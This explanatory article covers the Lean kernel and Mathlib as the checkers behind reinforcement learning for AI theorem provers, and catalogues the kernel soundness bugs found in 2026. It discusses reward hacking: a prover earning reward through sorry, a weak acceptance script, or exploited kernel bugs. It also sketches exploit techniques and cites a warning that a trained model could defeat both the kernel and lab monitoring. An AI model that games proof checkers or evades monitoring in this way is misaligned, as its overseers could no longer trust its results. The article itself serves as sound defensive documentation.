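# The Lean Kernel and Mathlib as Human-Built Foundations for Training AI Theorem Provers

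## How a Lean proof is written, checked and rewarded

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the first official release followed in June 2014. According to its reference manual, Lean aims to combine the trustworthiness of a small logical core with the convenience of heavy automation. That core is the kernel, which checks whether a finished proof is valid. Mathematicians also rely on Mathlib, a community-built library of definitions and proved theorems. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as the main reason to choose Lean over its rivals, because it covers most of undergraduate mathematics and has over two million lines.

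AI developers also use the kernel and the library to train theorem provers. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns to prove theorems from the outcomes of its attempts in Lean. This section follows one very small theorem from start to finish to show what such a system gets from Lean.

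### From a sentence to a formal statement

The theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper, the proof takes one line. If a is twice some number w1 and b is twice some number w2, then a + b is twice w1 + w2.

Before Lean can check anything, someone has to define "even". Lean's online textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, uses this example and defines a number a as even when there exists a number b with a = 2 * b. With that definition the statement looks like this:

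```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, `h1` and `h2` name the two hypotheses, and the conclusion comes after the statement's last colon. The proof goes after `by`, which is currently followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Evenness can be defined in more than one way. Mathlib counts a as even when a = r + r for some r, which works for any type with addition. An older version of the library used a = 2 * c, and according to a note in the source file, the switch left extra rewriting steps in several proofs.

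No program checks that the definition matches what people mean by "even". If someone had typed `a = 3 * b` by mistake, Lean would still accept the definition. The theorem `even_plus_even` would then be about multiples of three, and Lean would accept the proof below unchanged, because the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three.

### From tactics to a proof term

Here is the paper argument as a Lean proof:

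```lean
theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1
  obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2
  refine ⟨w1 + w2, ?_⟩
  rw [hw1, hw2, Nat.mul_add]
```

Each line after `by` is a tactic, a command that builds part of the proof. The first `obtain` unpacks the hypothesis that a is even into a number `w1` and the fact `hw1` that a = 2 * w1, and the second does the same for b. The `refine` line supplies w1 + w2 as the number whose double is a + b, which leaves the goal a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2). Then `rw`, short for rewrite, replaces a and b by their doubles and expands the right-hand side with `Nat.mul_add`, a distributive law from Lean's own library. Both sides are now the same expression, so `rw` closes the goal.

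None of these four lines reaches the kernel. Lean's textbook describes tactics as instructions for constructing a proof term, the fully explicit object that the kernel checks. The program that carries out the instructions is the elaborator, which turns the terse text a user writes into explicit terms. For this theorem the term has roughly the following outline, with the chain of equalities left out:

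```lean
fun a b h1 h2 =>
  Exists.elim h1 fun w1 hw1 =>
    Exists.elim h2 fun w2 hw2 =>
      Exists.intro (w1 + w2) (… : a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2))
```

`Exists.elim` lets a proof use a claim that something exists, and `Exists.intro` proves such a claim from an example and a proof that the example works. The distributive law appears in the omitted part only as the name `Nat.mul_add`. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* stress that a term refers to lemmas by name instead of copying in their proofs, and that a library of hundreds of thousands of theorems would not be feasible without this sharing.

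A machine can check such a term because Lean treats a proposition as the type of its proofs. Just as 3 is a member of the type `Nat`, a proof of a proposition p is a member of p, and a proof that p implies q is a function that turns any member of p into a member of q. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the type that the theorem states. According to Lean's textbook, a proof assistant's only other task is to help the user find the term. In the example, the term is a function that takes two numbers and a proof that each is even, and returns a proof that their sum is even.

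### The verdict

The kernel's only job is to take the statement and the term, compute the term's type, and accept the theorem if that type matches the statement. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because every tactic has to produce a term that the kernel then checks. If a bug in `rw` made it build a proof of a + b = 2 * (w1 * w2), the term's type would not match the statement and the kernel would reject the theorem.

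The table follows `even_plus_even` through these steps, in the order in which Lean's manual sets out the processing of a file.

| Step | What happens to the example | Who or what acts | Must users trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalization | The English sentence becomes a definition and a formal statement | A person, or an AI model that translates | Yes, since no program compares the two |
| Parsing | The characters in the file become a syntax tree | The parser | For the statement, but not for the proof |
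| Elaboration | The tactics run, and an explicit statement and proof term come out | The elaborator and the tactics | For the statement, but not for the proof |
| Checking | The type of the term has to agree with the statement | The kernel | Yes |

The answers in the middle rows are split because what users must trust depends on how they check the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, points out that an arbitrarily complicated program can produce a proof without adding to what users must trust, because the output still has to be a term in the kernel's language. The guide limits this to proofs that are exported from Lean and checked separately. Anyone who just runs Lean on a file also relies on the parser and the elaborator, which turn the text of the statement into the formal statement given to the kernel.

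Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use it by name. Lean stores the results of each file on disk, and another file can load them with an `import` line. `import Mathlib` loads the whole library without rechecking it. A prover working with Mathlib's definition of "even" would need almost no argument for our theorem, because Mathlib already contains `Nat.even_add`, the theorem that for natural numbers m and n, m + n is even exactly when m and n are both even or both odd.

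### Axioms and `sorry`

The kernel always checks proofs relative to axioms, which are statements that Lean takes as given. Lean's logic includes three standard axioms, and users can add more. A bad axiom can make false theorems provable. The blog post *The Math Is Haunted* (overreacted, 2025) declares an axiom that 2 = 3, uses it to rewrite the goal 2 + 2 = 6 as 3 + 3 = 6, and so proves the theorem without any error message. One can also derive a contradiction from this axiom, which makes any statement provable.

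`sorry` works the same way. The elaborator turns it into an axiom, `sorryAx`, which fits any goal. Lean prints a warning but no error, which mathematicians find useful because they can lay out a long proof first and fill the gaps later. Gaps in the lemmas a proof depends on are easier to miss, because the editor shows check marks for a proved theorem even if it relies on another theorem that uses `sorry`, as Lean's manual warns. The command `#print axioms` reveals these gaps by listing every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. In July 2025, overreacted ran it on the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and found `sorryAx` listed for the main theorem, even though the file contained a proof of that theorem.

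### The reward loop

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In formal-proof RL the model's action is to write a proof, and the score comes from Lean. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, write out a common form of the loop. The model receives a theorem statement and produces a group of candidate proofs. Lean runs on each candidate, which earns a reward r of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each candidate i, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

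Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at `even_plus_even` and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the passing proofs more probable and that of the failing ones less probable, with limits on how much the model can change in one step. The process then repeats with another theorem.

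The appeal is easy to see. For ordinary mathematical text, a developer can compare the final answer with a known one, which leaves the reasoning unexamined, or can pay people to mark the steps. Lean examines the complete proof, needs no human grader, and gives its verdict quickly. Kim and Yun allowed 15 seconds per check. (The limit has a price, since a valid proof that takes longer to check would earn nothing.)

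But a single pass or fail for a whole proof gives little information. If all eight attempts at a theorem fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from them, whatever the reason for the failures. Kim and Yun tried to get a training signal from failed attempts by using Lean's error messages. If a proof of five tactics breaks at the third, the first two tactics get one score and the last three get another. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style problems, two provers trained this way solved between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points more of the problems than before. On ProofNet, another benchmark, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.4. These figures compare each model before and after training, so they include whatever the pass-or-fail reward contributed. Kim and Yun also report that their method beat that reward alone in most settings.

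### What people put into the loop

No human grades the proofs, but people have done a great deal of work before the first attempt reaches Lean:

- Lean's designers chose the logic, meaning the rules of inference and the standard axioms. These settle what counts as a proof in the first place.
- Programmers wrote the kernel that applies those rules.
- Other programmers, many of them mathematicians, wrote the tactics. Without `rw`, a model would have to spell out each substitution in the even-numbers proof itself.
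- The library supplies lemmas such as `Nat.mul_add`. For harder theorems it also supplies most of the definitions that the statement needs.
- Somebody writes the problem statements, or picks informal problems and has a model translate them into Lean.
- Somebody writes the acceptance script, the program that runs Lean on an attempt and turns the output into a 1 or a 0.

A reward script that only searched Lean's output for error messages would give full reward to the one-word proof `sorry`, which produces a warning instead. The settings of comparator, the Lean developers' tool for judging untrusted proofs, show the kinds of things a careful script has to specify. According to Lean's package page, the user names a file with the statements to prove, a second file with the submitted proofs, the theorems to compare, and the axioms that a proof may use.

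The Lean developers' manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code written to trick the user, and recommends checking both with comparator. Training can reinforce invalid proofs without any intent to deceive, because the update strengthens any attempt that earned a 1, including one that passed because of a fault in the kernel or the script.

The other open question is whether the checker or the library limits provers more. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) describes a case in which the library limited a human. The usual proof that certain learning algorithms converge uses differential equations. The kernel was no obstacle to that proof, but Mathlib had very few results about differential equations, so Zhang formalized a different one. Even then, an identity about conditional expectations that a human reader finds straightforward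 took roughly 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. Zhang was working part-time and had started with no knowledge of Lean. An AI prover can write far more lines and may be able to formalize the missing material itself.

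## The kernel and everything else a proof depends on

A Lean file reaches the kernel as a series of declarations: definitions, theorems, axioms and new types. The kernel adds each declaration it accepts to a table called the environment. Later declarations can refer to it by name, as the even-numbers proof did with `Nat.mul_add`.

### What the kernel does to a declaration

According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, every declaration has to pass a few basic tests: its name must be new, its type must contain no stray variables, and its type must really be a type. For example, Lean would reject a definition that gave `Nat.succ` as its type, because `Nat.succ` is a value, the function that adds one to a number. Axioms don't have to pass any further tests.

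For a theorem, the kernel also has to compare the type of the proof term with the statement. It infers that type piece by piece:

- For a name, the kernel looks up the type in the environment.
- For a function `fun x : A => t`, it introduces a new variable x of type A and infers the type of t. If that type is B, the function has the type "for all x in A, B".
- For an application `f a`, it infers what type of input f takes, checks that a has that type, and substitutes a into the type of the output.

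The rule for applications catches misused lemmas. If a proof of `even_plus_even` passed the hypothesis `h1 : IsEven a` to a lemma that needs a proof of `IsEven b`, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the theorem.

Two types can match even if they are written differently, because the kernel compares them up to computation, a relation called definitional equality. It may replace a defined name with its definition, apply a function to its argument, or carry out a step of a recursive function. It also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, since in mathematics it only matters that a proof exists.

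### Universe levels and inductive types

Types have types too. The number 3 has type `Nat`, `Nat` has type `Type`, `Type` has type `Type 1`, and so on. These levels are Lean's universes, and propositions belong to the lowest one, `Prop`. The kernel computes the level of every type it encounters. If `Type` were a member of itself, one could rebuild a version of the paradox that Bertrand Russell found in 1901, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

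A "for all" type normally sits at least as high as the types it ranges over, but a proposition stays in `Prop` even when it quantifies over every type in some high universe. A mathematician can therefore make a statement about all groups or all topological spaces in a given universe and still get a member of `Prop`. The kernel handles this with an operation on levels, imax(u, v), which is 0 if v is 0 and the larger of u and v otherwise.

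Most of the types that mathematicians use are inductive, meaning that a list of constructors generates all their members. The natural numbers have two constructors:

```lean
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ (n : Nat) : Nat
```

From these lines the kernel generates a recursor, `Nat.rec`, which has roughly this type:

```lean
P zero → (∀ n, P n → P (succ n)) → ∀ n, P n
```

If P is a property of numbers, this is the principle of induction. If P n is a type of data, the recursor defines functions by recursion. The kernel also creates a computation rule for each constructor, and the next example uses these rules.

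The kernel must reject some inductive types. Consider a type `Bad` with one constructor, which builds a member of `Bad` from any function of type `Bad → False`. Let f be the function that takes a member of `Bad`, extracts the function inside it, and applies that function to the member itself. Then f has type `Bad → False`, so the constructor turns f into a member of `Bad`, and applying f to that member proves `False`. The kernel prevents this by rejecting any constructor whose argument is a function that takes the new type as an input.

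Rocq, an older proof assistant with a similar logic, has recursive functions and pattern matching built into its kernel, along with a checker that makes sure the recursion is legitimate. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes that checker as a past source of soundness bugs. Lean's recursors make it unnecessary, although the code that generates them is itself complicated.

### Checking that 2 + 2 = 4

The shortest proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in Lean is a single word:

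```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

`rfl` is short for reflexivity, the fact that everything equals itself. The proof term behind it has the type 4 = 4, while the theorem states 2 + 2 = 4. The kernel therefore checks whether 2 + 2 and 4 reduce to the same value.

Addition is a recursive function of its second argument, with two rules: a + zero is a, and a + succ n is succ (a + n). Writing 4 as succ 3, 3 as succ 2 and so on, the comparison runs as follows:

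```text
2 + 2          against   4
succ (2 + 1)   against   succ 3
2 + 1          against   3
succ (2 + 0)   against   succ 2
2 + 0          against   2
2              against   2
```

The kernel computes each side only until a constructor appears on the outside. When both sides start with `succ`, it removes one `succ` from each and compares what is left. The two sides of the last line match, so the kernel accepts the theorem. For 2 + 2 = 5, the same steps would lead it to compare 2 with 3 and eventually `zero` with `succ zero`. Since `zero` and `succ` are different constructors, the kernel would reject the proof.

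For a variable n, `rfl` proves n + 0 = n because the first rule applies directly. It does not prove 0 + n = n, because neither rule applies unless n is known to be `zero` or a successor. Proving that theorem requires induction, so the proof term uses `Nat.rec`.

The trace follows the definition of addition, but the kernel normally takes a shortcut. It stores numerals as binary numbers, and when `Nat.add` is applied to two of them, it calls a number library to add them in one step. Without the shortcut, adding a million to 2 would take a million steps.

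No algorithm can settle every question of definitional equality in Lean, so the kernel uses heuristics and sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. Carneiro also reproduces a counterexample by Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel in which the kernel's reduction of a small proof runs forever. His own checker stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib. These failures can make a kernel reject a correct proof but not accept a wrong one.

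### The three axioms

Lean's kernel works without any axioms, and its theory without them is weaker than ordinary mathematics. Three standard axioms make up the difference. Lean declares them roughly as follows, leaving out universe levels and implicit arguments:

```lean
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

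`propext`, or propositional extensionality, makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. A proof can then replace one with the other inside any larger expression.

`Quot.sound` is an axiom about quotients, which mathematicians use to treat related objects as the same. The integers modulo 5, for example, are a quotient of the integers in which numbers that differ by a multiple of 5 count as equal. The kernel provides the quotient type and the rule for computing with functions on it. The axiom adds that if two objects are related, their images in the quotient are equal. It also lets Lean prove that two functions are equal when they give the same output for every input.

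`Classical.choice`, Lean's axiom of choice, takes a proof that a type has a member and returns a member of that type. According to Lean's manual, the standard library uses it to prove the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition is true or false.

The axioms can block computation because they have no definitions to unfold. As Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains, a number that comes from `Classical.choice` may never reduce to a numeral in the kernel. A `rfl` proof about such a number can then fail even when the statement is true. This matters little to mathematicians, since they can still prove facts about the number in other ways.

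### Is the theory consistent?

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean's theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Logicians instead compare it with a theory they already trust, usually ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Benjamin Werner did this in 1997 for a close relative of Lean's theory, the calculus of inductive constructions. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the two translations, one encoding ZFC in type theory and the other encoding a version of the type theory in ZFC extended with a series of inaccessible cardinals.

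An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC on their own. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any exist. These cardinals matter here because each higher universe in Lean contains the one below it as a member, and each step up needs another inaccessible cardinal to hold the corresponding sets.

Mario Carneiro's master's thesis of 2019, *The Type Theory of Lean*, did the same for Lean itself. It showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with n inaccessible cardinals, for every finite n. (One proof can only mention finitely many universes.)

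Relative consistency does not guarantee that two theories agree, because consistent theories can prove different theorems, even about whole numbers. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that Lean and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language for statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is such a sentence, so Lean's theory can prove it if and only if this extension of ZFC can. The result does not guarantee a proof in ZFC alone.

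These are good reasons to trust the theory, though the case has gaps. Carneiro points out that his thesis covered an earlier version of Lean, and that the current version has new rules for inductive types and structures. The consistency proof therefore no longer applies directly, although a dissertation by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Carneiro also found an error in the thesis's proof that every term has only one type, up to definitional equality. He still believes the result, and the consistency argument can be made without it, but a proof that a type checker works correctly would need some form of it.

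### A sound theory and a correct program

The results above are about rules on paper, but the reward in training depends on a C++ program that is supposed to follow them. Even if Lean's theory is consistent, a bug in that program could let through a proof of 2 + 2 = 5. Lean 3, the previous version, had no reported soundness bugs in its kernel in its whole release history. Lean 4's kernel has had several, some introduced when its developers added features to make it faster.

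Developers defend the kernel mainly by keeping it small. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, listed a "small trusted kernel" among Lean's main features. Dvořák (2025), who had been telling people for years that Lean has a small core, asked other users in *Trusted codebase size* how many lines it has. Floris van Doorn, a co-author of the 2015 paper that described Lean, tentatively put the official kernel at about 20,000 lines. He added that it was not designed to be as small as possible and that its boundary is not entirely clear. Separate checkers that can handle all of Mathlib were smaller, at about 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including code for printing results.

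Twenty thousand lines is less than 1% of Mathlib's 2.5 million, so the kernel is small next to what it checks. One person can also write another, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* considers realistic for a determined amateur. But 20,000 lines is a lot to read in search of a single mistake, and some of the code is there for speed or convenience:

- **Numerals.** The kernel has built-in code for 15 functions on natural numbers, including addition, multiplication and division.
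- **Strings.** It stores text as strings and converts it to lists of characters only when it has to.
- **Nested inductive types.** A user can define a tree whose branches form an array of smaller trees. The kernel temporarily replaces `Array Tree` with a special-purpose type, checks the result, and translates it back. Lean 3 did this kind of translation outside the kernel.
- **Structures.** The kernel has a direct operation for reading a field of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. It also treats any pair p as equal to the pair built from p's two halves.

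Each of these adds something that can go wrong. For example, the number shortcut is valid only if `Nat.add` is addition. The official kernel does not check this, as Carneiro notes, so it would be unsound if someone replaced Lean's basic definitions with others of the same name. Lean does not support such replacements. Carneiro's checker tests that `Nat.add` obeys the two rules for addition before using the shortcut.

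### The whole trusted base

The kernel also relies on the machine it runs on and on other software, much of it far larger than the kernel. The table lists what has to work once the kernel has the right statement. The final column assumes that the user exports the proof and checks it with at least one other kernel, such as nanoda, an independent implementation in Rust.

| Part | What has to be true | Does a second kernel help? |
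|---|---|---|
| Lean's logic and axioms | The rules do not lead to a contradiction | No, since every kernel follows the same rules |
| Kernel program | It applies the rules correctly | Yes, unless both kernels have the same mistake |
| Compiler | It turns the kernel's source code into machine code with the same behaviour | Yes, if the kernels use different compilers |
| Runtime | It manages memory and stores expressions correctly | Yes, if the second kernel does not run on Lean's runtime |
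| Number library | Its arithmetic on large numbers is right | Yes, if the kernels use different libraries |
| Operating system and firmware | They load the right files and run the programs faithfully | Only with a different system |
| Hardware | It computes without errors | Only on another machine |

Running several kernels on a proof narrows the risk to mistakes the kernels share. Comparator can do this, but according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, users still have to trust the code that connects comparator's steps and the sandbox in which it builds the submitted proof.

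### How `native_decide` enlarges the trusted base

A finite calculation can prove many statements, such as that a particular number is prime. Lean's `decide` tactic has the kernel carry out the calculation by its usual reductions, which can be very slow because the kernel wasn't designed for heavy computation. The `native_decide` tactic instead compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program, and accepts the program's answer as true.

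The compiler thereby joins the trusted base. So does every place where a programmer has told Lean to run different code from the code in the definition. Programmers do this for speed, with annotations such as `implemented_by`, and the replacement code can even be in C or Python. Lean does not check that the two versions agree. The following lines show what can happen:

```lean
def fast (_ : Nat) : Bool := true

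@[implemented_by fast]
def slow (_ : Nat) : Bool := false

theorem t1 : slow 0 = false := rfl
theorem t2 : slow 0 = true := by native_decide
```

The kernel proves `t1` from the definition of `slow`. For `t2`, Lean runs `fast` instead of `slow` and gets `true`. The two theorems contradict each other, so any statement can be proved from them. This doesn't require exploiting a bug, since every part of Lean works as its developers intended.

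`#print axioms` shows when a theorem depends on native evaluation. After Colboubrani (2025) proved 1 + 1 = 2 with `native_decide`, the command listed the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool`. At that time the kernel called the compiler's machinery while checking a proof. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a new design, in which the tactic runs the calculation first and then adds its result as an axiom. Since version 4.29.0 each such calculation has had its own axiom, with `_native` in its name. Lean's developers removed the old machinery in version 4.35.0, so the kernel is simpler and no longer calls the compiler. Users who accept these axioms still rely on the compiler as much as before.

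Mathlib bans `native_decide` because of this larger trusted base, as Carneiro explained in a 2025 abstract on his checker. Other people also build on Mathlib's proofs, so a wrong answer from one compiled program could spread to thousands of theorems. A daily job supports the ban by rechecking Mathlib with nanoda against a list of permitted axioms. Hanson (2026) noted in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* that the list would expose a `native_decide` proof.

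Other projects may reasonably decide differently. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers, has an outside program search for a certificate and then runs compiled Lean code to verify it. Lean's developers consider such uses of compiled code generally trustworthy, because the code is fixed and they have vetted it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI prover that can write its own definitions and annotations, since it could produce something like `t2` by accident or because training rewarded it.

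### Stored proofs and the LCF design

Lean keeps the full proof term of every theorem. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants follow a different design, which Robin Milner developed for the LCF system in the 1970s. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recalls that Milner created the programming language ML for this purpose.

In an LCF-style system, a theorem is a value of a special type, often `thm`. ML's type system ensures that only the kernel's functions can create values of this type, and each function applies one rule of logic. For example, one function takes a theorem "p implies q" and a theorem "p" and returns the theorem "q". Tactics can be arbitrarily complex, but they must use the kernel's functions to create a `thm`. Since the kernel must have derived every `thm` step by step, the system can discard the derivation, which saves a lot of memory.

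The kernels also differ in what is built into them. HOL starts from a few principles of logic and functions, and its users derive inductive types and recursive functions from those. For instance, they can define the natural numbers as the smallest set that contains zero and is closed under adding one, and then prove that induction holds for it. A mistake in the code that automates this would cause an error message but could not produce a false theorem, because every step still goes through the kernel's rules. In Lean, the code that checks inductive types and generates recursors is part of the kernel, so a mistake there can make false statements provable. Paulson argues that this difference makes systems like HOL safer, and that storing proofs is not worthwhile.

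Because Lean stores proofs as terms, a user can export a finished proof and check it with a program that shares no code with Lean. In the basic LCF design, checking a theorem again requires rerunning the script that produced it inside a compatible system. Exporting the term is useful for proofs from an AI prover, whose tactics may run arbitrary code. A developer can run that code in a sandbox, take out only the resulting term, and check it somewhere the prover's code cannot reach.

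## Errors found in the kernel, and the kernels built to catch them

Checking an exported proof in a secure environment only helps if the checker is correct. In 2026 several people, most of them working with AI, found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, which are errors that let it accept a proof of a false statement. Other kernel faults, such as crashing or rejecting a correct proof, only deny a prover a reward it earned, whereas a soundness bug can reward it for an invalid proof.

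### From one false proof to every theorem

In Lean, `False` is a proposition with no proofs. Formally, it is an inductive type with no constructors. A recursor needs one case for each constructor, so the recursor of `False` needs no cases at all, and it turns a proof of `False` into a proof of anything:

```lean
theorem two_add_two_eq_five (h : False) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  h.elim
```

Lean is right to accept this theorem, which states only that if `False` had a proof `h`, then 2 + 2 would be 5. But if a bug let someone construct `h`, the same argument would prove 2 + 2 = 5, the Riemann hypothesis, and its negation. Proving any other false statement would have the same effect if Lean can also prove its negation, because the two proofs together give a proof of `False`.

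A prover that learned to exploit such a bug in training could earn full reward on every problem. Proofs that don't rely on the bug remain valid, and anyone can recheck an existing library with the corrected kernel.

### A malformed number and a stray variable

In early January, Hanson (2026) posted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. It relied on a metaprogram, which is Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file and can create declarations. The metaprogram gave the kernel a definition whose value looked like a natural number but was a malformed object in memory. The kernel compares numbers with fast built-in code, and according to that code, the object was neither greater than a certain number nor less than or equal to it. Any statement can be proved from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. `#print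 axioms` listed only `propext`, so its output did not reveal the problem.

The missing check was whether the object was a number. Two tools for rechecking suspicious proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, also accepted the file. SafeVerify loads Lean's compiled files, which preserve the malformed object. Comparator rejected the file because it first writes the proof out as text and then reads it back in, which turned the object into an ordinary number and removed the contradiction.

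Hanson wasn't sure this counted as a soundness bug, and the developers who replied disagreed about it. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, argued that no kernel can protect itself once an attacker can put arbitrary data into its memory. He described everyday Lean as a fast path for well-meaning users, and thought its weaknesses against hostile users were systemic and probably unfixable. SafeVerify's developer agreed that comparator's design was safer, but thought a kernel with built-in arithmetic ought to make that arithmetic robust. Within six hours of Hanson's post, the developer had changed SafeVerify to reject such proofs.

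Bug #14484 was a mistake in the kernel's own rules for declarations. When the kernel checks the body of a function, it introduces temporary variables called free variables. These have no meaning outside the function, so a leftover variable whose type is a proposition p would act as a proof of p that nobody has given. The kernel checked for leftover variables in ordinary definitions and theorems, but not in opaque declarations, whose values it never unfolds.

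Patrick Hulin found the gap with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, an attacker could exploit it only with a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove the conjecture for most of a century.

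On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent kernel, accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug as #14576.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the temporary types that the kernel builds for nested inductive types, such as the one that stands in for `Array Tree`. `Array` has one parameter, the type of its entries, which also appears in the data that an array stores. Other types have "phantom" parameters, which appear nowhere in the stored data. For instance, a type of measurements could have a unit such as metres as its parameter but store only a number.

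When the kernel built the temporary type, it dropped any phantom parameter. It then checked the temporary type, so it never checked the expression supplied for that parameter. An ill-typed expression there was enough to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

No one would have triggered this bug by accident, because the elaborator reports an error when a user writes such a type in the normal way. Kumar's file used a metaprogram to send the declaration directly to the kernel. But unlike #14484, the bug also worked on exported proofs. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 warn that an attacker could exploit it even when the user ran comparator.

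Nanoda did check the expression, so it did not have this bug, but it had a different one. When a proof reads a field of a structure, the term names the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. The disproof combined the two bugs by using an expression that the official kernel never checked and that nanoda checked but wrongly accepted.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out about a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof passed only because the copy of nanoda was a week old. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested another explanation: models strong enough to find the official kernel's bug had only just become available.

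De Moura's team had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report. Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. The kernel now also checks the types of phantom arguments.

Some people in the discussion suggested restricting metaprograms so that nobody could write this attack. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can still bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject ill-typed declarations itself, whatever their source.

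De Moura also wrote that such bugs are "going to keep happening" and that AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs, in a comment quoted in a security advisory from Openwall (2026). The blog post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* warns that a model that has learned through reinforcement learning to defeat both the kernel and a laboratory's monitoring systems could probably fool many human readers too. The post announced a public wager that an AI-generated Lean proof would fool experienced Lean programmers within a year.

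### The search for more errors

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers look for other mistakes, using an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity. The system found mistakes that required six separate fixes. As before, an attacker would need a metaprogram to exploit any of these mistakes, but this time nanoda caught them all.

Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) classify three of the six mistakes as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. The other two had no known effect on soundness. The table lists the confirmed soundness bugs of July and August together with Hanson's malformed number. Its last column assumes that comparator runs only the official kernel.

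| Error | What the kernel failed to check | Found by | Gets past comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed number (January) | Whether an object in memory was really a number | Hanson | No |
| #14484 | Whether an opaque declaration contained leftover variables | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| #14576 | Whether the expression given for a phantom parameter had the right type | Kumar and Gopinathan; Kumar used AI | Yes |
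| Universe levels | Whether a type's level could turn out to be `Prop` | Selsam's search | Yes |
| Reserved names | Whether a new name clashed with the kernel's names for temporary types | Selsam's search | No |
| Module system | A condition in the system that controls what files can see of one another | Selsam's search | No |

The bug with universe levels shows why the kernel must identify which types are propositions. The kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so Lean must not let a function return different results for them. Suppose a function could take a proof of "p or q" and return "left" or "right" depending on which half the proof established. When both halves are true, one proof could give "left" and another "right". Since the proofs count as equal, "left" would equal "right", and `False` would follow. Lean forbids such functions, but the rule only works if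 the kernel detects when a type is, or could become, a proposition.

Lean's developers also added checks that were not needed to block any known exploit. For example, the kernel now tests several of its internal assumptions instead of relying on them. Comparator's public website began running nanoda by default, and the developers set up daily tracking of nanoda so that their tools would no longer use an outdated copy.

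### Kernels written by other people

An external kernel reads exported declarations and checks them from scratch. According to Lean's June 2026 slides, having several kernels is useful because if one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one must be wrong, and the disagreement can reveal a bug that neither would have shown alone. How well this works depends on how different the kernels are.

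Nanoda shares no code with the official C++ kernel. Lean4lean, the kernel that Carneiro wrote in Lean, derives directly from the C++ code, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation", according to *Lean-for-Lean*, its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Lean4lean did turn out to contain the phantom-parameter bug.

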